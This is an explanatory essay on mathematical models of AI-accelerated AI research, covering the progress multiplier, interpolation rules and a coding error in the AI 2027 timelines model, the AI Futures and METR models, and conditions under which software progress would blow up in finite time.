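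Another reason Kokotajlo and Lifland give for keeping diminishing returns out of M is that the adjustment depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose β is 0.5, so that S rises with the square of the research stock. With constant effort, S then grows by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth falls. A multiplier that included diminishing returns would have to rise on the absolute scale and fall on the percentage scale. Human-only research time avoids this problem because the time people need to get from one S to another is the same on either scale.

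The AI Futures Project's newer model has no separate estimate of H. AI help raises research effort, the effort accumulates into a stock, and β determines how much S rises as a result. Lifland says on AXRP that the model simulates the years since the early or mid-2010s and sets β to fit that history. This seems better than guessing H directly, since nobody has much experience estimating how long today's staff would need to build a superintelligent researcher. Running the older forecast's 19 years through the newer model as if they were years of progress at today's pace would still be a mistake, because they already include the difficulty that β represents.

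### If experiments set the pace

The discussion so far assumes that AI can double research effort. Epoch AI points out that this may overstate the case for a software-driven acceleration, since progress probably also depends on experiments, which better software may not make much cheaper. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which would make sense if developers need more compute to discover and test better algorithms.

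*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes this to its limit. It uses the Jones law with compute for experiments as the only input, so labour doesn't appear at all. After a period of adjustment,

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\text{growth rate of experiment compute}$$

The adjustment takes only months when compute grows as fast as it has been, for the same reason that the effect of a one-off doubling of effort fades faster in a fast-growing field. If experiment compute grows fourfold a year and λ/β is 0.95, S grows about 3.7-fold a year. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, S grows only 1.9-fold.

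If training compute slows in the same way, effective compute grows a little under fourfold a year instead of about 15-fold. The paper applies the result to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will first complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend would suggest. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

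The model's most important assumption is that experiment compute, rather than labour, determines how fast algorithms improve, and the evidence for the model is only partly relevant to it. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods stay the same and compute varies, time horizon rises with compute at a roughly constant proportional rate. This supports the link from training compute to capability but doesn't show what determines the speed of algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is open to dispute and says that the model would stop applying if a software-only acceleration began.

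An appendix adds human labour, giving it a weight of 0.67 in research effort and compute the other 0.33. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the compute-only version. The two versions therefore give similar forecasts for a compute slowdown, but they differ greatly on the effect of AI help. If AI multiplied research labour a hundredfold with no change in experiment compute, M would stay at 1 in the compute-only version, but would be about 22 with a labour weight of 0.67 and no further loss from crowding (λ = 1).

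## How forecasts make the multiplier rise with capability

A one-off jump in M raises software growth only temporarily, so a forecast of lasting acceleration needs a rule for how much each improvement in AI raises M. Forecasters have guessed M at two milestones and interpolated between them, calculated M from the research work that AI can take over, or measured how fast AI's contribution has been growing and extended that trend to future dates. The choice of rule matters most while M is still close to 1, because most of the calendar time in a forecast passes during that period.

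### Interpolating between two guesses

Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines model for AI 2027 fills in the values between two guesses. Its simpler version extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI reaches the superhuman coder. The median M was about 1.1 at the start, in early 2025, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 8.5. The code kept track of p, the share of the gap that AI had crossed, in 2024-months. That amounts to counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. M then rose by the same exponential interpolation as in the takeoff forecast, so halfway to the superhuman coder it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to write something else. He wanted to interpolate M − 1, the extra speed that AI adds, and put the 1 back afterwards (M₀ and M₁ are again the multipliers at the two ends):

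$$M(p) = 1 + (M_0-1)\left(\frac{M_1-1}{M_0-1}\right)^{p}$$

This gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. His intuition was that doubling the percentage speed-up is about equally hard at any level, so going from 10 to 20 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 100 to 200 per cent. The code stored M − 1 as its parameter but added the 1 before interpolating instead of after.

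| Share of the gap crossed | M in the code | M as intended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both columns start and end at the same values, but they produce different dates. If software supplies half of ordinary progress and compute keeps its normal pace, a gap of 60 2024-months, roughly the model's median, takes 31 months with the values in the code and 39 with the intended ones. When the forecasters corrected the full simulation, its median date became nine months later.

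The slip matters because M starts close to 1. It would make almost no difference in the takeoff forecast's first gap, where M rises from 5 to 25. The halfway value there would be 10.8 under Lifland's intended rule and 11.2 under the other.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, found the symptom before anyone had found the cause. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, ran the speed-up equation backwards, on the grounds that 2025 is not a special year and a sound equation should give sensible values for earlier ones too. It gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022. If the factor compares research with and without AI, that would mean AI tools were slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022–2024 sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent. titotal also worked out what it would take to get 1 in 2022 and 1.1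 in 2025 from the same equation: the superhuman coder's M would have to be only 1.17.

Two of titotal's other objections concern the same term. The first is that the timelines model gave substantial weight to a case in which time horizon grows "exponentially", but the speed-ups apply there too, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially in calendar time. (The forecasters have since added that the label describes the trend before AI speeds up research.) The second is that the term had a large effect on the forecast despite having so little justification. When titotal ran the more detailed version with Lifland's settings, removing the speed-ups moved the median arrival date of a superhuman coder four years later. Another reader who ran the published code got a shift of a little over two years.

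The forecasters accepted the point about the past. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) explains the coding error and tests the corrected formula. Before looking at the formula's results, the forecasters collected six estimates of M for past models, with GPT-2 (2019) set to 1. The formula roughly matched these estimates. This is fairly weak support, because all six came from the forecasters and people working with them. The match shows that the formula fits their beliefs about past values of M, which nobody has measured directly.

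They also mention a smaller mismatch that the correction does not fix. The model used 1.1 as the speed of software research relative to 2024, but they estimate that M was already between 1.03 and 1.08 during 2024, so the increase since then was less than 10 per cent.

Even corrected interpolation doesn't model what makes M rise. Someone who thinks a chip shortage will hold back AI-assisted research can only lower the final M by an amount they judge reasonable, and they still have to choose the shape of the path to it by intuition.

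### Calculating M from the work AI takes over

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates the research process step by step. M is an output of the simulation, and the model has no formula for it.

As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. This share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve against the logarithm of effective compute. By default the curve levels off at 105 per cent, so that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of exactly 100 per cent, people would always remain better at some tasks, which the forecasters think is unrealistic. AI also becomes more efficient at each task after it first learns to do it.

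The model then combines human and AI work into a single amount of coding labour:

$$L_C = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -2$$

Gᵢ is the total human and AI labour on task i. Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity function. It is a kind of average over the tasks, and the exponent ρ determines how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If ρ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and labour on any task is as good as labour on any other. As ρ approaches zero, it approaches a geometric average, in which only percentage changes count. Below zero, the tasks with the least labour limit the total, and as ρ falls further, the total gets closer to the amount of labour on the task that has the least.

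Suppose AI can do half of all coding tasks at almost no cost, and the human coders move to the other half, which now gets twice the labour. With ρ at −2, coding labour rises by a factor of 2.8. If no task could make up for another at all, coding labour would only double.

A large number of coders working side by side gets less done than a few very fast ones. The model therefore takes roughly the square root of coding labour, so that a hundred times as many coders are worth as much as coders who work ten times as fast. It feeds the result into a second constant-elasticity function, which combines it with the compute available for experiments, Cₓ, to give experiment throughput, X:

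$$X = \left(w\,C_x^{\,0.65\rho} + (1-w)\,L_C^{\,0.5\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = -0.155$$

The 0.65 represents diminishing returns to compute, so ten times the chips count as about 4.5 times as many. The exponent ρ is now only slightly below zero, so coding and compute can substitute for each other to a fair extent, but not without limit. The weight w sets this limit, which is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and no extra chips. The forecasters' 90 per cent range for the limit runs from 2 to 201 times, so they are very uncertain about it.

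With a limit of 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, coding twice as fast multiplies throughput by 1.3, ten times as fast by 2.1, and a hundred times as fast by 3.9. AI 2027's older guess was a little higher, with an M of 5 for a superhuman coder that sped up coding about a hundredfold.

Throughput measures how many experiments the project completes, and research taste (θ here) measures how much each one is worth. By default, a median researcher has a taste of 1 and someone in the top 0.1 per cent has 3.7. AI taste, measured in standard deviations above the median researcher, rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. The project's taste is the average over its researchers after AI has replaced everyone whose taste is worse than its own. Replacing the weakest researchers barely changes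 that average, so AI taste contributes little at first and much more after it surpasses that of the best researchers.

Research effort is throughput times taste, R = θX, and it raises S according to the Jones law. A higher S raises effective compute, which automates more coding tasks and improves taste, and the cycle repeats. M at any moment is R with AI divided by the R that the human staff could manage alone. Until the automated coder arrives, most of the rise in M comes from coding. After that, the shortage of chips limits the gains from faster coding, and taste becomes the main source of the rise. Whether taste alone could then make each doubling of M quicker than the last depends on how it compares with β.

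This is clearly better than drawing a curve between two guesses, because it explains how a change in compute or staffing affects M. But it relies on more guesses, including some about things nobody has seen. Within the human range, the exponential formula for taste agrees with a survey of 12 people. At nine standard deviations above the median, the formula makes each experiment about 45 times as valuable as a median researcher's, before the model's upper limit on taste reduces the figure. No researcher has ever had taste that good, so there is nothing to check this figure against.

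The original version also had to estimate how much effective compute it takes to automate all coding. It did this by extending METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon reached a length that the forecasters judged sufficient. The model uses time horizon for nothing else, but the date of the automated coder depends heavily on it.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa built his simpler model for METR partly to remove this dependence. He notes that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In his view, time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin that parameter down, and a more direct measure, such as how much AI speeds up people's work, could give much narrower ranges. He also wanted something easier to understand. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures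 Model, and two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\left(C_{\text{half}}/CS\right)^{v}}$$

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of all AI R&D tasks, coding or otherwise, that AI can do. C_half is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v determines how quickly f rises from there. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as before. The tasks that AI can do are never a bottleneck.

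Rearranging the second equation gives

$$\frac{1}{1-f} = 1 + \left(\frac{CS}{C_{\text{half}}}\right)^{v}$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which AI multiplies research labour. The part of this factor above 1 therefore doubles at regular intervals when effective compute grows at a steady rate. Lifland had intended M to behave this way in the timelines model. Kwa assumes that S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Given his range for v, the part above 1 then doubles every 5 to 14 months.

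Values from the middle of Kwa's ranges illustrate the effect on M. If AI can do 37.5 per cent of the tasks at the start of 2026, it multiplies research labour by 1.6. A year later, it can do 60 per cent of them, and the factor is about 2.5. At that pace, AI reaches 99 per cent of tasks in late 2031. Kwa's full simulation, which also includes a slowdown in compute and the extra speed from AI, has a median of 2032.

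M rises much less than the labour factor because α, the exponent on labour, is only about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges. A labour factor of 2.5 gives an M of 1.2. Even at 99 per cent automation, where AI multiplies labour a hundredfold, M is only 2.6, or 5 with the largest α he allows. In most of his simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, but most of that increase comes from growth in compute and staff. This explains why Kwa found that changing labour's share of research effort hardly affected the date.

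Kwa made three assumptions that he regards as conservative: AI never reaches 100 per cent of tasks, work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and capability doesn't grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do. Unlike the AI Futures Model, his model multiplies powers of labour and compute together, which is less conservative because unlimited compute would then bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Lifland finds that implausible. Kwa is less sure, and adds that the choice makes little difference to the result because the ratio of compute to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant years.

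The model doesn't include research taste as a separate skill, and Kwa offers the model as a way to predict when research will be automated, not how fast progress will be afterward. He takes his result as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions hold in a simpler model. That seems fair, but the two models are far from independent, because both use the Jones law and the S-shaped curve, and Kwa took his parameter values partly from other timelines models. He doubts that anyone can test the model on years before 2025, because AI automated so little research then.

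### Extrapolating by date

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began to rely less on time horizons too. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduces a model with only three parameters, which follows coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. It assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months:

$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift (U) of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for U − 1. U − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028.

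Of the three estimates, the doubling time affects the date most. A doubling time of 7 months would delay the automated coder by more than eight months, and one of 3.5 months would bring it forward by more than six. Requiring an uplift of 40 instead of 20 would delay it by only five months, because doubling the target adds about one doubling time. The full AI Futures Model gives a required uplift of 32 in the median case, which adds less than four months. If today's uplift were 1.5, the delay would also be five months.

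The evidence for the doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. U − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's estimate is longer, at 5 months, because he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is rising more slowly.

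The AI Futures Project acknowledges that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant exaggeration would matter less for the doubling time than for the level, but the two surveys also differ in other ways. The 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. Because the two figures measure slightly different things, they are weak evidence of a trend. For the level, Kokotajlo takes 1.04 as something like a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

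To see what this rule would do to a forecast if U were a progress multiplier, start with an M of 1.5 and let M − 1 double every five months. The human-only research time in the next 24 months is

$$\tau = \int_0^{24}\left(1 + 0.5\cdot 2^{t/5}\right)dt = 24 + \frac{0.5\times 5}{\ln 2}\left(2^{24/5}-1\right) \approx 121\text{ months}$$

The project covers about 27 of these months in the first year and 93 in the second, when M climbs from 3.6 to 15. With M fixed at 1.5, it would have covered 36 over the two years. M grows fast but stays finite at every date. In this formula, M depends only on the date, so a year of rapid progress does not bring the next doubling forward.

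Kokotajlo's figures are for coding uplift, not for the progress multiplier M. In the illustrative throughput function above, coding twice as fast gives an M of about 1.3, and coding 20 times as fast gives 2.6. So M would only double over the 21 months in which he has coding uplift rising from 2 to 20, apart from any improvement in taste. Using his figures directly as values of M would greatly overstate the research done by 2028.

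A rule that depends only on the date also can't respond to events, such as companies buying fewer chips or pausing their training runs, so the AI Futures Project uses the trend mainly to set up its full model. The forecasters give the model today's uplift and the speed at which U − 1 is doubling, and these replace time horizon in determining how much effective compute full coding automation requires. The model then calculates the path from compute, labour and AI help as before. There, U − 1 grows roughly exponentially for some time and then faster as the automated coder approaches, because the curve for coding tasks is heading for 105 per cent and so reaches 100 per cent at a finite point. Kwa's curve never reaches 100 per cent, and U − 1 keeps doubling at a regular rate.

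The project can also set up the model with time horizon or the leading AI company's revenue, and it reports that the resulting dates are surprisingly similar. Kokotajlo says he guessed his parameters without working out what they implied, and he counts the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is probably a modest reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

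### What the choice does to the date

Replacing interpolation with the structural calculation has a large effect. With Lifland's median parameters and a time-horizon trend that grows faster than exponentially, the simpler AI 2027 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, also with his median parameters, put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided this roughly five-year difference as follows.

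| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Weaker effect of AI help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to software progress | 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the first item came from new data showing that time horizons at 80 per cent reliability had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied. Most of the remaining delay came from modelling changes, which the forecasters say affected their views more than new evidence did.

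The two years attributed to AI help have two causes. The old model treated a permanent doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of software growth, and it overestimated how much AI systems short of the superhuman coder speed up research. The coding error accounts for half of that overestimate. The other half comes from the interpolation Lifland intended, which still gives a higher M before the superhuman coder than the structural calculation does. Even with the error fixed, the old model would therefore have forecast considerably faster progress before full automation than its successor does.

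The size of the shift depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The version in which time horizon grows exponentially with effective compute gives September 2028, a difference of three and a quarter years. The forecasters' own dates have also moved earlier since December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

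## When compounding leads to hyperbolic growth or finite-time blow-up

When progress raises M, growth feeds on itself, while diminishing returns pull the other way. To compare the two effects, suppose that M rises as a power of S:

$$M \propto S^m$$

The feedback exponent, m, is the percentage rise in M that follows a one per cent rise in S. If m is 0.5, S has to quadruple for M to double. Suppose also that human staff and compute stay fixed, so that research effort rises only because M does. R is then proportional to S^m, and the Jones law becomes

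$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{1+m-\beta}$$

The constant k now includes the fixed human effort and compute. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, g = kS^(m−β), so whether growth speeds up or slows down depends only on whether m is larger than β.

If m is below β, research difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to do research, so the growth rate of S falls, though S still rises without limit as a power of time. If m equals β, the two effects cancel and S grows exponentially. If m is above β, every gain in S raises its growth rate, and S passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is hyperbolic growth, the simplest kind of finite-time blow-up.

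### The blow-up date

A one per cent rise in S changes g by m − β per cent, and S itself rises at the rate g. Therefore

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = (m-\beta)\,g^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{g(t)} = \frac{1}{g_0} - (m-\beta)\,t$$

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The quantity 1/g is the time S would need to grow 2.7-fold at its current pace. When m is above β, this time shrinks by the same amount every month until it reaches zero, at

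$$t^* = \frac{1}{(m-\beta)\,g_0}$$

If m − β is 0.2 and g₀ is 5 a year, t* is 1/(0.2 × 5), or one year. The growth rate is continuous, so 5 a year would multiply S by 148 over a year if it stayed constant. Tenfold growth a year, Epoch AI's best guess for the present, is a rate of 2.3, which would put the blow-up 2.2 years away. The table shows how far S rises from 1 for three values of m − β, all with a g₀ of 5.

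| Time | m − β = −0.2 | m − β = 0 | m − β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 months | 16 | 43 | 1,024 |
| 11 months | 26 | 98 | about 249,000 |
| 12 months | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

In the last column, S rises 32-fold whenever the time left before blow-up halves, so most of the growth happens in the final weeks. As the first column shows, a project can fall short of the threshold and still improve very quickly for a while.

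The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that he isn't sure anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The date t* is best read as the point before which something outside the model must start to limit growth. The formula is still hard to use for forecasting because it divides by the small difference between two uncertain numbers, m and β. If β is 0.8, the blow-up comes after one year when m is 1, after two years when m is 0.9, and never when m is 0.8.

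Growing inputs change the picture on both sides of the threshold. Let h be the growth rate of the effort that staff and chips would supply without AI. When m is below β, growth in S no longer dies away but settles at

$$g = \frac{h}{\beta - m}$$

If h is 0.5 a year and β is 0.5, S grows in the long run at a rate of 1 a year when M is constant and 2 a year when m is 0.25. The growth rate stays doubled because M keeps rising with S, whereas a one-off jump in M would raise it only temporarily. When m is above β, growing inputs make the blow-up happen sooner. In the one-year example, an h of 0.5 a year moves it from twelve months to just under ten.

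### The same condition in terms of r

Epoch AI reaches this threshold from the case in which AI does all the research. The research input is then the compute available for running AI researchers, multiplied by how efficiently they run. With the compute fixed, input rises in proportion to S. Research effort is input to the power λ, so m equals λ, and the condition that m exceeds β becomes

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

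Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the same condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and explain it with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Research gets harder in both cases, but the doublings get faster only if each one needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce doubles each time.

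AI can also improve in ways other than becoming cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson handle this by counting a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. Another way is to replace λ/β with m/β, which has a simple meaning. S is proportional to the research stock Q raised to the power 1/β, so

$$M \propto Q^{\,m/\beta}$$

and m/β is the number of doublings of M that come from one doubling of the research stock. At exactly 1, M rises in a straight line with the research done and exponentially in calendar time, as it did under linear interpolation. Above 1, it blows up.

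Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent in the law of motion, which is 1 + λ − β, or 1 + m − β in the notation used here. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Epoch AI's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.5. Putting Epoch AI's 2 into Ord's equation would make m − β equal to 1 instead of 0.5, which would halve the predicted time to blow-up.

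### How long each doubling takes

Forecasters often describe the acceleration with the doubling ratio, b, the duration of one doubling of M divided by that of the doubling before it. For M to double, S has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m). This multiplies the growth rate of S by 2^(1−β/m), so

$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m\,-\,1} = 2^{\,1/r\,-\,1}$$

where r stands for m/β. An r of 2 gives a b of 0.71, an r of 1 gives 1, and an r of 0.5 gives 2. No value of r, however high, takes b below 0.5.

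If the first doubling takes T₁, then n doublings take

$$T_1\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

When b is 1, n doublings take nT₁. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings multiply M by 1,024, more than the 400-fold rise in AI 2027 between the superhuman coder and artificial superintelligence.

| b | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 days | 13 months |
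| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 21 months | 104 months |

With b at 0.7, all the doublings after the tenth would happen within the following 11 days. Values of 0.7 and 1.2 give similar results only over the first two doublings, which take 6.8 months in one case and 8.8 in the other. At that stage, anyone measuring M with an error of 20 or 30 per cent would struggle to tell the two apart.

The figures Kokotajlo and Lifland chose for AI 2027 imply a b of about 0.7. Between the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent one, their multipliers imply an r of about 2.8, which gives a b of 0.64. In the last gap, M doubles three times and the median of 95 human-only years doubles the research stock 1.9 times, so r is about 1.6 and b is 0.78.

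### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Model has no single m, because coding, research taste and compute all contribute to M. To judge how strongly AI feeds back on itself, the AI Futures Project considers a special case called the taste-only singularity. The project examines whether each doubling of M would still take less time than the last once AI does all the research, if only research taste were improving. In this case, m is the number of times better taste doubles the value of each experiment for each doubling of effective compute.

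With Lifland's median parameters in the December 2025 version, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so b is 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 20 per cent longer than the last, and there is no taste-only singularity. But 38 per cent of the simulations do have one, and in 17 per cent of them all, the acceleration is at least as steep as in AI 2027.

The forecasters attribute most of the change since AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. They based that estimate on how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures of skill. This is some evidence, but nobody knows whether research taste will follow the same pattern. The median case is also near the threshold, since m would equal β if taste improved 27 per cent faster with effective compute.

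Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the real model includes growing compute and some further gains from coding. With these values of m and β, feedback from taste eventually makes S grow 4.7 times as fast as it would with M constant and the same growth in other inputs (0.315 divided by 0.067). The feedback is therefore still very strong when it falls slightly short of the threshold, although S takes years to reach that pace if the other inputs grow slowly.

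Kwa's simpler model is much further from the threshold. In his model, M grows no faster than S raised to the power of his labour exponent times v, the parameter that sets how quickly automation spreads. Across the ranges he allows, that product is at most about 0.23, while β is at least 0.3, so growth would slow down at every setting if staff and compute were fixed.

### A test that works for any growth law

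A power law is convenient, but nothing guarantees that AI progress follows one. Ord therefore considers a general law, dS/dt = f(S), in which the speed of progress can depend on S in any way. Each small gain dS takes a time of dS/f(S), so the time needed to climb from the starting value to infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{S_0}^{\infty}\frac{dS}{f(S)}$$

If f stays positive and this integral converges, its value is the date at which S blows up. If the integral diverges, S is finite at every date. For the power law, the integral converges when m is greater than β and gives the blow-up date derived above.

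Ord then gives an example that falls between exponential growth and blow-up:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S\log S$$

The growth rate is log S, so it rises without limit and S eventually overtakes every exponential. But S never blows up in finite time, because the integral of 1/(S log S) is log(log S), which goes to infinity, though extremely slowly. S grows as a double exponential. If it starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 would make the integral converge, and S would then blow up in finite time.

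A law like this could arise if S were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord concedes that the range of such laws is narrow and that diminishing returns or duplicated work could easily push growth outside it. He thinks the in-between kind of growth becomes much more likely once the model accounts for how long each trip round the loop takes.

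Ord also concludes, more practically, that nobody can establish a blow-up from measurements over a limited period, because the integral depends on the values of f at arbitrarily large inputs. For example, if monthly growth in some measure of AI goes from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, and keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure grows only as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Under a power law, by contrast, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, falls in a straight line, so a growth rate that went from 10 to 20 per cent in one month would become infinite a month later. Ord still treats an estimate of r above 1 as limited evidence for a blow-up, but he would also want to know how the estimate has been changing.

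The choice of scale matters less for this question than for most, because S and log S go to infinity on the same date, if they do so at all. However, a quantity can become infinite without AI becoming unlimited in any important sense. For example, if a system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, while its success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Ord says METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. He also points out that even unlimited effective compute might not produce good results on tasks where nobody can score the answers.

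### The blow-up inside exponential interpolation

Ord's integral has the same form as the one that converts human-only research time into calendar time, with the gap extended to infinity. It can therefore show what happens when a forecaster takes M to be exponential in human-only research time and never stops. If M = M₀e^(cτ),

$$t^* = \int_0^{\infty}\frac{d\tau}{M_0e^{c\tau}} = \frac{1}{cM_0}$$

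which is finite for any positive c. Each doubling of M takes the same amount of human-only research, and the project does that research twice as fast each time, so b is 0.5, the lowest value that any power law could approach.

In the first gap of the takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, M rises from 5 to 25 over four human-only years, so c is ln(5)/4, or 0.40 a year, and t* is 0.50 years. The gap takes 0.40 years, so if the same rule continued, M would become infinite five weeks after the superhuman AI researcher arrives. If the rule continued past the last gap, M would become infinite about eight days after artificial superintelligence arrives.

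The forecast doesn't behave this way, because each gap has its own c. Each doubling of M takes 1.7 human-only years throughout the first gap, 5.7 throughout the second and 32 throughout the third, so the difficulty rises only at the two milestones between gaps. This is harmless for estimating the time from one milestone to the next, but extending the last curve past artificial superintelligence produces a blow-up caused by the interpolation.

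### What r might be

The table lists estimates for several fields of software, with the b each would imply if AI did all the research. Epoch AI produced the software estimates, and Eth and Davidson report the central values for the fields other than chess. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming is a method of finding the best solution under simple numerical constraints.

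| Field | Central estimate of r | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 | 8 to 4.4 |

Four of the five software estimates are above 1, but none differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount. The chess estimate is only slightly more than one standard error (0.15) away from 1, and the 90 per cent range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI puts most weight on chess, where its data are best. For each of the other software fields, it had a single average growth rate for efficiency and measured research input by counting the people who wrote relevant papers.

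The theory depends on the efficiency of running AI, since that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. But the vision estimate measures training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a system needs, so the dividing line for those fields isn't exactly 1.

Eth and Davidson prefer the vision estimate to the chess one as a guide to AI, and cite preliminary work at Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models. They then raise their estimate to a range of about 1 to 4, for two reasons. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains made after training, such as better prompting and software tools built around the model, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might raise it by another factor of two. But the historical data come from a period of rapidly growing compute,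 so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is fixed. At the bottom of that range, each doubling of M takes twice as long as the last, and at the top, about 0.7 times as long.

Davidson's separate estimate of 1.2 implies b = 0.89, and the survey-based value of 4 from Kokotajlo and Lifland implies b = 0.59. The two estimates are based on doublings of different things, so averaging them would make little sense.

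### Doubts about compute and data

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper behind Epoch AI's estimates, and Matthew Barnett doubt that software can accelerate on its own, because better software also depends on more compute and more data. The compute argument affects both how to estimate r and the threshold r has to pass.

The standard estimates divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth in the number of researchers, so they attribute to researchers whatever additional chips contributed. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.67 in research effort and experiment compute has a weight of 0.33, as in the appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Suppose also that compute had been growing three times as fast as the number of researchers. An apparent r of 1.4 would then correspond to a true r of 0.84. If AI afterwards multiplied the labour while the number of experiments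 stayed the same, only the labour share would feed back, and the effective r would be 0.57. These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that correcting for compute could change the forecast from accelerating progress to progress that fizzles out.

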